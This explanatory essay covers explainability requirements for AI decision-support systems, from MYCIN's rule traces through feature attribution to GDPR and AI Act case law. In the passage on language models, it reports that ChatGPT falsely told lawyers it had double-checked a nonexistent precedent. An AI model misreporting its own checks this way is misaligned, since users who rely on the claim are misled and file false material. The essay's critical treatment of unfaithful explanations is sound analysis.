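# Requiring AI decision-support systems to explain their advice and answer questions about it

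## What is being required, and where the requirement came from

A *decision-support system* is a computer system that informs a person's decision. Examples include a program that proposes a drug dose, a bank's credit-scoring system, and the tool an employment office uses to estimate a jobseeker's chances. The *user* is the person who receives the advice and decides, such as a doctor, loan officer, or caseworker. Under a requirement to explain, the system must give understandable reasons for its advice, state what is likely to follow from acting on it, and answer the user's questions about it.

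Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient with heart failure digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is toxic at doses close to the useful one. She enters the patient's data, and a dosing program recommends a reduced dose. It displays the reason, which is that it multiplies the dose by 0.75 when serum calcium is above 10, as this patient's is. It also displays a warning that the full dose could set off a dangerous arrhythmia, because high calcium and digitalis both make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from the natural pacemaker. The doctor asks whether the advice would change if she lowered the calcium first. It would, because the factor returns to 1.00 when calcium is 10 or below.

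The exchange is invented, but the threshold and the factors come from a real program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which researchers at MIT built in the 1970s. Swartout described it in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). The program could print the rule about calcium, including what happens below the threshold, but could not produce the remark about the heart.

That gap is a reason to keep the three parts separate when writing a requirement. A *reason* is a factor that an explanation says led the computation to its output. A *consequence* is what is expected to happen to the patient if the user follows or rejects the advice. A system can give reasons without consequences. For example, a credit model that can list every input behind a score may contain nothing about what would happen to the applicant if the bank refused the loan. A buyer who writes "the system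 shall explain its recommendations" has asked for reasons at most.

The third part needs a limit because no system can answer every question. An *answerable query* is a question about the advice that the system must either answer from its own data, computation or records, or report that it cannot answer. The question about lowering the calcium qualifies because the program can redo the calculation. Its answer is also a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of which change to the inputs would have changed the output. If the doctor asks whether the patient will remember to take the tablets, the program should respond that it has no information on this.

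### Explanation, justification and general information

From here on, an *explanation* is a statement to a person of why the system gave a particular output, whereas a justification gives grounds for thinking that the output is right. The two often coincide, so people confuse them. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis on explanatory dialogue, describes an imagined case in which they differ. Oliver applies for sickness benefit, and the agency refuses, saying that he could look for other work that his condition does not prevent. The caseworker's real reason is that Oliver lives in a neighbourhood with repeated reports of welfare fraud, and the caseworker suspects him of faking his symptoms. The stated reason may be a respectable argument for refusing, but it is a false account of why the agency refused.

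An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Oliver's letter is plausible but unfaithful. Some of the Digitalis Advisor's explanations failed in the opposite way, because they printed the program's steps accurately but did not help doctors understand them.

A doctor needs both a faithful account of what the program did and a justification for it, and she needs to know which one she is reading. A faithful account might tell her that the program multiplied the dose by 0.75, but she also has to determine whether that is good medicine before she signs the prescription.

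General information about how a system works is different from an explanation of its advice in a particular case. According to Berman, the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network in 2020, trained on records of earlier jobseekers, that predicts the probability that a newly registered person will find a job within six months. The tool then recommends what support the person should get. This description is useful, but it is the same for every jobseeker in Sweden and doesn't explain why the tool recommended against support for a particular person.

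### Who the explanation is for

The Swedish tool also shows that one output may need to be explained to different people. The user is the caseworker, who has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Caseworkers got a list of ten factors, such as the length of unemployment and the city of residence, with no indication of how each had contributed. One complained that they couldn't understand "what tilts the scale" when the answer was no.

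The *affected person* is the person the decision is about, here the jobseeker, who received a written statement naming the main factors. Agency staff had written the template, and software filled it in. An affected person typically wants to know whether they can challenge the decision and what might change it. Berman similarly argues that a relevant explanation can help a rejected loan applicant contest the refusal or get a different answer next time.

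An auditor or investigator reviews cases later, or looks across many at once, to find out whether the system behaves as it should or what went wrong in a particular case. Auditors have time for material that would be useless to a caseworker handling a case, and they depend on records that someone must have decided to keep.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, argue that most current explanation methods serve this last group. These methods explain how the algorithm decided, while a practitioner wants to know why the recommendation makes sense. They observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts, which is enough to show that the difference exists but not how common it is. Their proposed remedy, systems that prioritize contextual plausibility over strict correspondence to the algorithm where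 appropriate, deserves more caution. It is close to what happened to Oliver. A fluent account of why a dose is medically sensible does little to help the doctor if the program reached the dose by some other route, because she will then check the wrong thing.

### Replaying the rules

The idea that such systems should explain their advice goes back to the first medical expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. A typical rule was that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

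Explanation entered MYCIN partly by accident. According to the team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings the group realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In 1973 Anthony Gorry of MIT argued in an essay that a program for experts must be able to explain its actions in terms a physician can understand, and the Stanford group took up the demand. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

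Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session with MYCIN in their paper *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN restates its interpretation of her question, then prints the goal (to find the organism's category), the facts already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen), and the rule that the answer would complete: if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one level up, to the reason for finding the category. HOW moves down, to the way a fact was established. When the doctor asks how the program established the oxygen result, it names rule 27 and the weights that rule assigned. When she asks how it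 established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of each consultation, which the team called a history tree. Each node held a goal, the rules tried for it and, for each rule that failed, the cause of the failure. The program could therefore also explain why it had ruled something out, by reporting what had blocked the rules that would have concluded it. After the consultation, a separate component took questions in ordinary English, matching them against about fifty patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. It recognised five types of question about a case, including how the program knew a value, how it had used one, and why it had never asked about one. This early list of answerable queries had strict limits. To learn whether two organisms were the same, for example, a doctor had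 to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers herself.

Faithfulness was hardly an issue. The rule on the screen was a translation of the rule that had run.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked doctors whether they wanted any of this. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated community doctors, out of 149 the researchers had approached. Among other things, the physicians rated fifteen possible demands on a consultation system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

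| Demand on the system | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physician users | 1.42 |
| Be portable and accessible at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

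The surveyed physicians put explanation first and infallibility below the midpoint. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate. That conclusion goes further than the data, which record opinions about systems that few respondents can have used. The sample was also local and partly self-selected. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, although in their recommendations they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.

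They advised designers that a system should justify its recommendations in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". A persuasive explanation is safe only when the advice is right. *Over-reliance* means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and *appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people readier to accept advice can increase both over-reliance and the acceptance of good advice, and a survey of preferences cannot show which effect is larger.

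### What a trace leaves out

The first serious criticism of rule replay concerned the content of its explanations. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Advisor and voice their questions, which he answered himself. He did no formal analysis, but the transcripts suggested three kinds of question (Swartout, 1983, *XPLAIN*). Some were about method, such as how the program calculated its target level of the drug. Others were about what the program's own questions meant. One participant, for example, could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging. The third kind asked for justification. One user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

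The program could not have given that explanation. When asked about calcium, it printed that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to its "reasons of reduction". The second step is bookkeeping, more likely to confuse a doctor than help her, and neither step mentions what calcium does to the heart. Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used medical knowledge to write the code, but the code ran well without it. Clancey found the same thing in MYCIN. He argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules compress underlying models of disease and can be justified only by appealing to that deeper knowledge.

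One easy remedy was to attach prepared text to each part of the program. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code and the text independently, so nothing guarantees that they still match, and that somebody must foresee every question. His own system, XPLAIN, generated the advisor automatically from two stores of knowledge. One held facts, such as that raised calcium can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The other held principles of treatment, such as that a patient with a factor that worsens a drug's harmful effects should get less of the drug. XPLAIN recorded how it had combined them and drew its justifications from that record. Someone had to write down the medical knowledge explicitly before the program could cite it. XPLAIN also had no way to detect when a user understood a term in the program's questions differently from how it was meant.

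Johanna Moore, who worked with Swartout later in the decade, started from the problem of misunderstanding. People who consult a human expert often miss the point of the first explanation and ask again. MYCIN could not handle this because it treated each question in isolation, and its developers found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Moore and Swartout argued in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* that explanation is a dialogue, and that expert systems of the time could neither clarify a failed explanation nor take a follow-up question in context. Their system planned each explanation and stored the plan's goal, strategy, and assumptions about the reader, so that it could revise the plan if the user was still puzzled. A year later, in *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) let users select the part of an explanation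 they wanted to ask about. This made it much easier for the program to work out what a question referred to, but only because it had recorded how it composed that part. To answer follow-up questions, a system therefore needed a record of the conversation as well as of its computation.

### When the rules disappeared

All of this work assumed that people had written the rules. These rules were often too crude for the cases they had to cover, and models that learn patterns from past examples predicted better. A learned model still performs a definite sequence of operations, which a program can print. Berman gives the example of a loan application assessed by a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. The application fails because 88 of 100 trees vote no, and the first tree alone uses about a dozen conditions on savings, employment, age and housing. The printout is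 faithful to the model's operations, but no loan officer could use it. Some learned models, such as small decision trees and linear formulas, remain readable, but for most others, replaying the trace no longer gave a useful explanation.

Designers turned to approximate explanations. The most common method, *feature attribution*, gives each input a number for its share in the output, and the Swedish list of ten factors derives from it. MYCIN's explanations were faithful by construction, but an approximation can be wrong, so someone has to test whether it is faithful.

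Large language models changed the problem again, because they produce explanations in fluent prose and respond to any follow-up question. A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. Berman recalls the American lawyers who in 2023 filed a brief citing six nonexistent precedents supplied by ChatGPT. They had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it had double-checked and that the case appeared in legal databases. Newer models can display a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This resembles the old trace, but the rules MYCIN displayed were the ones that had produced its conclusion, whereas the reasoning a language model displays is not guaranteed to have produced its answer.

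## Deciding whether a system has to explain itself

Requiring a system to explain itself adds expense, takes users' time, and may rule out the most accurate model on the market. Anyone who writes this requirement into a contract should therefore know what it is for. Supporters argue that explanations let users catch the system's errors, let affected people contest decisions and plan around them, and allow someone to be held accountable for the result. These purposes call for different explanations, and a system may need to serve only one of them.

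### Catching the system's errors

The argument from outcomes starts from the premise that every system sometimes gives wrong advice. Organisations leave the decision to a person partly so that she can catch those cases, which she can do only if she can check the advice. For many outputs, such as a risk score, she has little to check except the grounds on which the system produced it. If she cannot see those grounds, she has to accept or reject the advice blindly, and errors get through.

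Several philosophers reply that tested accuracy is enough. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) sets out their arguments before answering them. In the best known, Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. London held that when causal knowledge is so limited, preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one harms patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

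Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from an opaque program if the program is reliable. Their standard of reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well and still fail the standard, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability for other purposes, which they can achieve without it. Reliability can justify a user's belief in the output, statistics on outcomes can reveal discrimination, and a list of the features the system used can help a user reconcile its advice with her own judgement.

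Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but objects to how his opponents measure them. An accuracy figure describes only the system, whereas a person makes the decision about the patient after seeing the system's output. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive scored 55.5% unaided and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one, because they put in less effort.

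These results show that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He blames the methods, because participants who saw such explanations could not predict the system's outputs any better than before. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they understood the system. That is a fair reading, but it means a buyer cannot assume that installing a standard explanation method will improve anything. In the more encouraging studies, researchers designed explanations for the particular task to make the advice easier to check.

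Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions despite all this, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. His dispute with London then becomes an empirical one. Someone who agrees with London should ask for a trial of doctors using the system with and without explanations, not just a test of the system alone.

An explanation may also reassure a user when it should not. Boris Babic and colleagues raised this concern about health care in a paper summarised in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They point out that explainable AI, in the usual sense, fits a readable function to the outputs of an opaque one, which still produces the advice. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if the readable function agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong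 in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also shows two almost identical heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network relied on. One is supposed to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky, and the other why the same image might show a transverse flute. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis, although the map for a different diagnosis might have looked the same.

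*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (Hastings Center Report) answers that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system, raise the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A buyer can test the claim about accuracy, but the help with justification is more doubtful. A clinician who defends a decision with an inaccurate account of the system's grounds gives the patient the same kind of explanation that Oliver got in the benefits agency's letter, even if she believes it.

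### Contesting decisions and planning around them

A refused loan applicant might have a complaint if nobody could tell him why he was refused, even if the lender's model made fewer mistakes than any loan officer. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses this kind of complaint to argue for a right to explanation. One of its examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs because of a complex, proprietary model of teacher performance. Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

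Vredenburgh starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is being able to tell decision-makers what they need and value, adapt their behaviour to the rules to reach their goals, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She argues that this interest weighs heavily in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because officials there control important benefits and burdens. In her view, opaque rules threaten this interest, and explanations protect it better than the alternatives, with tolerable drawbacks. She regards a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion that meets these conditions, so she concludes that people have a right to explanation.

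The claim that explanations are better than the alternatives needs the most defence, because evidence of wrongdoing is easier to supply and might seem sufficient. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result. Most applicants lack that kind of legal help and would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it measured it well, so they also need to know why the employer treats the score as relevant.

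She asks for something different from what most explanation software produces. To contest a decision, people need the rule and its justification. To plan, they need to know what generally brings about the desired result, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Neither requires a trace of the individual computation. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm that looked for welfare debts by spreading each claimant's yearly income evenly over fortnights, so people with seasonal work received mistaken debt notices. Once the method became public, they could show the error without a detailed account of their own case.

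Explaining decisions only by general rules limits the burden on institutions, but it brings back Rudin's problem. Vredenburgh lets an institution decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate the model. If the rules and the model disagree on an applicant's case, the applicant will get a false explanation, which she considers useless or harmful. Her answer is that the right to an explanation does not apply when the stakes are low. When they are high and the institution is imposing harms or distributing entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. When it is distributing benefits, she allows more abstract explanations. She also wants institutions to provide free expert help, since many people could not use even a good explanation on their own.

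Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is a general right to an explanation. They argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or worse than another way of securing the same good. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider those cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems.

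Outcome statistics, which Krishnan recommends for finding discrimination, are the most obvious substitute for explanations. They work well for a regulator with access to thousands of decisions, but a person with one refusal letter has no such access, and his complaint may not be about discrimination. As Buijsman notes, people can agree on all the facts of a case and still dispute the reasoning, which they can do only if they know what it was. Karlan and Kugelberg's objection also matters less to someone specifying a single system than to a legislator. They reject a general right to an explanation but allow exceptions, so whoever specifies the system has to find out whether its decisions are among them.

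Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a certain kind of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. They avoid describing the duty in terms of a right to explanation. On their account, a decision-maker who follows a score without understanding it may wrong even an applicant who never asks for reasons.

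### Answering for the decision

People who are accountable for a decision have to give the reasons for it. If an official followed a system's score, those reasons include the reasons for the score. When nobody can explain the score, the official points to the system, the supplier points to its test results, and nobody can say what went wrong or how to prevent it next time.

London objects that this holds programs to a higher standard than people, and Zerilli and colleagues make the same objection. Doctors often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and the reasons people give afterwards may be rationalisations. People can also give false reasons without a computer's help, as Oliver's caseworker did.

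Vredenburgh escapes the charge because her argument applies to any opaque institution. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns what he is accused of. Buijsman replies instead that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to evaluate. Buijsman also suggests that the practice of explaining important decisions probably arose because it improves them, but this is speculation. A better reason for treating people and AI systems differently is that one can question a caseworker, compare her answers with the file, and discipline her for lying, none of which is possible with a bare score.

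Explaining a mistake helps less with correcting it than the accountability argument suggests. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the similar shape and colour. Buijsman expects most errors to be subtler, but he adds that even developers who know the cause can often do little except retrain the model on more or different data.

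His own proposal is to make sure that someone can explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the system. One of his examples is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described in a paper on human control of automated decisions. A program scores incoming claims and pays the high-scoring ones automatically. An employee evaluates the rest without help from the program, and can therefore give the reasons for rejecting a claim. In a breast-screening trial in Sweden, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. Such arrangements depend on people keeping their judgement separate from the system's. The insurer's works only as long as employees regard the claims that reach them as complicated rather than suspect.

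### Using a model that people can read

Whether a system should have to explain itself is a different question if its model isn't opaque, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions seldom require an opaque one. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She compares it with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. For everyone else they predict no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of true and false positives.

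CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a fourth rule would have to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A short list has practical advantages over a long questionnaire. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A judge can check three rules by hand. She can also see what they leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is.

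Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. When the data are a table of meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple models. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team far more, because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about it. Buijsman also cites several studies that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. If Rudin is right, buyers often do not face the choice London describes between the two. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference for interpretable medical AI against the accusation that it is a "lethal prejudice". That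 accusation also assumes that the preference leaves patients with less accurate systems.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data and rests partly on her own projects. She thinks designers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but admits that readability is much harder to define for images. Building readable models also takes expertise that many organisations lack. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it may prevent people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original data, or from getting the best decisions out of clinician and machine together. On that view, a readable model is worth choosing only if it serves those purposes. A readable rule gives the true reason for a prediction, but it may still be a bad rule, and a court that uses it still has to justify it to the person affected. A young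 man can understand that his age and sex produced the prediction and object that his sex should not count.

Rudin suggests two possible mandates for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would prohibit an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A buyer can write the milder version into a tender without waiting for legislation. A model may also be opaque only because the company that owns it hasn't disclosed it, which a contract can sometimes fix. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS indicates that people could interpret it if the company disclosed it.

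### Questions to ask of each output

A single system's outputs can need different treatment, as the insurer's payments and referrals do, so the specifier should ask the following questions about each output separately.

1. **Who acts on it?** If the system acts by itself, no user is there to catch errors, and an explanation cannot help one. In medicine, Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. If a person acts, what matters is what that person already knows.
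2. **Can that person verify the output without an explanation?** If she can look and see whether it is right, the argument from outcomes gives her little reason to want one. If the truth will emerge only years later, or never, the grounds may be all she has.
3. **How much time does she have?** An explanation that takes longer to read than the decision allows belongs in training beforehand or in a record for later. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, proposes a design framework that fits explanations to the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time pressure.
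4. **What does an error cost, and who pays?** Where mistakes are cheap and reversible, occasional errors may cost less than explaining every output. Where they are expensive, the buyer should want evidence that the explanation helps users catch them.
5. **Who may contest the decision or have to answer for it?** If anyone may, somebody needs the reasons, even if the user did not.

The answer to the last question can create a duty to explain even when the other answers don't, so it is a mistake to stop after finding that the user doesn't need an explanation. The table applies the questions to three invented but ordinary cases.

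| | Sepsis alert | Loan refusal | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nurse or doctor | Loan officer | Driver |
| Verifiable without an explanation | Partly, by examination and tests | No | Usually, by looking at the road |
| Time available | Minutes | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Cost of an error | Untreated sepsis, or needless antibiotics | Lost opportunity for the applicant | A crash, or needless braking |
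| Who may contest it or ask about it | Patient, family or hospital reviewers, afterwards | Applicant | Investigators or insurers, afterwards |
| Explanation at the moment of action | Only if the alert recommends treatment | Yes | No |

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. If a sepsis alert only prompts a nurse to examine a patient, she can do so without knowing why it fired. An explanation would delay her, and a wrong one might direct her attention to the wrong organ. If the alert recommends antibiotics, the doctor needs to know which measurements raised the score and how old they are, because she may know that one of them is a typing error or the effect of last night's surgery. Buijsman favours a design that largely avoids this problem, in which a system built by Zhang and colleagues suggests hypotheses and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty.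 Clinicians still make the diagnosis, and can explain it by the test results without mentioning the system. Buijsman notes that this assumes clinicians keep their own ability to judge which tests a patient needs.

The loan officer is in a much weaker position, because she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid the loan, and so can't find out that the advice to refuse was wrong. She has time to read an explanation, and the applicant has a strong interest in one, but it has to do more than reproduce the model's arithmetic. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that technical explanations of credit scores often fail to give consumers knowledge they can use, and that lenders owe them a legal justification as well. In one of its examples, an applicant learns that the lender would have approved the loan if he had been 50 or younger.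 He can't change his age, but the explanation may give him the grounds he needs to challenge the refusal, provided that it accurately reflects how the model scored him. If the lender gave him only a respectable justification, he wouldn't learn that his age had counted against him.

A driver who hears a collision warning should look and brake. She has no time to read even a short sentence about closing speed, and on a clear road she can see the other car. In fog she can't, so her trust in the warning has to rest on how the system performed in tests with real drivers. London's argument fits this situation best. The manufacturer can explain beforehand in which conditions the sensors tend to fail. If the alarm sounds on an empty road and the driver later asks why, the car can give a cause only if it kept the sensor readings.

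## Checking what people affected by a decision can demand

A bank that refuses a loan may be legally required to explain its decision to the applicant. To find out, it can check, in order, whether the law covers this kind of decision, whether the decision affects the applicant seriously enough, who owes the explanation, what the explanation must contain, and what the bank may withhold. The European Union has the most detailed rules on these points, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that humans make with an AI system's help.

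### Whether there is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to give the person information about the logic of such a decision without being asked, around the time it obtains their data. Article 15 lets the person request this information, then or later.

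A decision-support system appears to fall outside Article 22 because it leaves the decision to a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that apparent exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, the agency described its method in general terms and kept the rest secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

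The Court held, in a ruling quoted by the law firm Michalsons, that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' warning that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection. The agency would then say it had decided nothing, and the bank would say an employee had decided, but the bank could not explain a score whose method it didn't know.

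How strongly a user must draw on a score is still uncertain. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so SCHUFA is at one end of the range. A bank whose loan officers overrule the score in a third of cases is in a better position, but the rate alone doesn't prove much, because officers may agree with a sound score after checking it properly. A bank that wants to rely on its officers' judgement should therefore record why they accepted or rejected the advice, as well as how often.

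The Swedish employment service calculated its own predictions, so the Court's reasoning about closing a gap between two organisations doesn't apply. It would matter instead whether the caseworker had a real say in the decision. Caseworkers may be deciding in name only if they can't tell what led to a prediction and have only a few minutes for each jobseeker.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so involving a human in the decision doesn't remove the right. These systems are listed in Annex III, which includes tools for recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, education and policing. Article 86 excludes the Annex's second entry, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic.

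Article 86 also leaves out most medical software, because it covers systems listed in Annex III and medical devices come under a different annex. A dosing program like the Digitalis Advisor would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, so the patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the dose. A patient ranked by an emergency triage system does have that right, because Annex III lists such systems. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply to the dosing advice either if the doctor really weighs it.

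### Whether it affects the person enough

The GDPR doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect, but Recital 71, part of its introductory text, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without any human intervention. The amount of money at stake can be small. In the leading case on explanations, the customer lost a phone contract worth €10 a month. Nobody asked the Court whether that was serious enough, but the case went ahead on the assumption that it was.

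Article 86 uses the same test and, in the wording that *EU AI Act* reproduces, also requires the person to "consider" that the effect harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This second test depends on the person's own view, so an organisation would be unwise to reject a request merely because it sees no harm.

### Who has to explain

Under the GDPR, the duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. Since the SCHUFA judgment, it also falls on a scoring agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency then has to comply with Article 22 itself, rather than leaving compliance to the lender. A lender that also decides automatically remains responsible for its own decision.

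Article 86 instead puts the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A city that buys a benefits tool must therefore explain its decisions even though another company built the tool, and it can do so only if that company supplies the necessary information. The city should secure that information before signing the contract, because otherwise it may have to explain a score that its supplier refuses to discuss.

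### What the explanation must contain

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that it did not. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of "the decision reached", and recitals help to interpret a law but aren't binding by themselves. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the safeguards for automated decisions without mentioning explanation. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision is made, so they can concern only how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats their wording, and Wachter and her co-authors concluded that it has the same limit. On their reading, an applicant refused credit could learn what kinds of data the scoring model uses,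 but not why it gave her the score it did.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information about a system's logic must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not a programmer, and must help her use her other rights. She can hardly contest a decision if she knows only how the system generally works. They also doubted the sharp distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision, since someone who fully understands a deterministic model and knows the inputs can work out why it gave a particular result.

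The CJEU largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that because of trade secrecy it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

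The company had told CK little of use. It gave her a score and stated that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. The Austrian court found in October 2019 that this did not explain how the company had predicted her behaviour. The company supplied nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again. This time the Vienna court noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the assessment sent to the phone operator had led the operator to refuse her.

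An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose, at a minimum, the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

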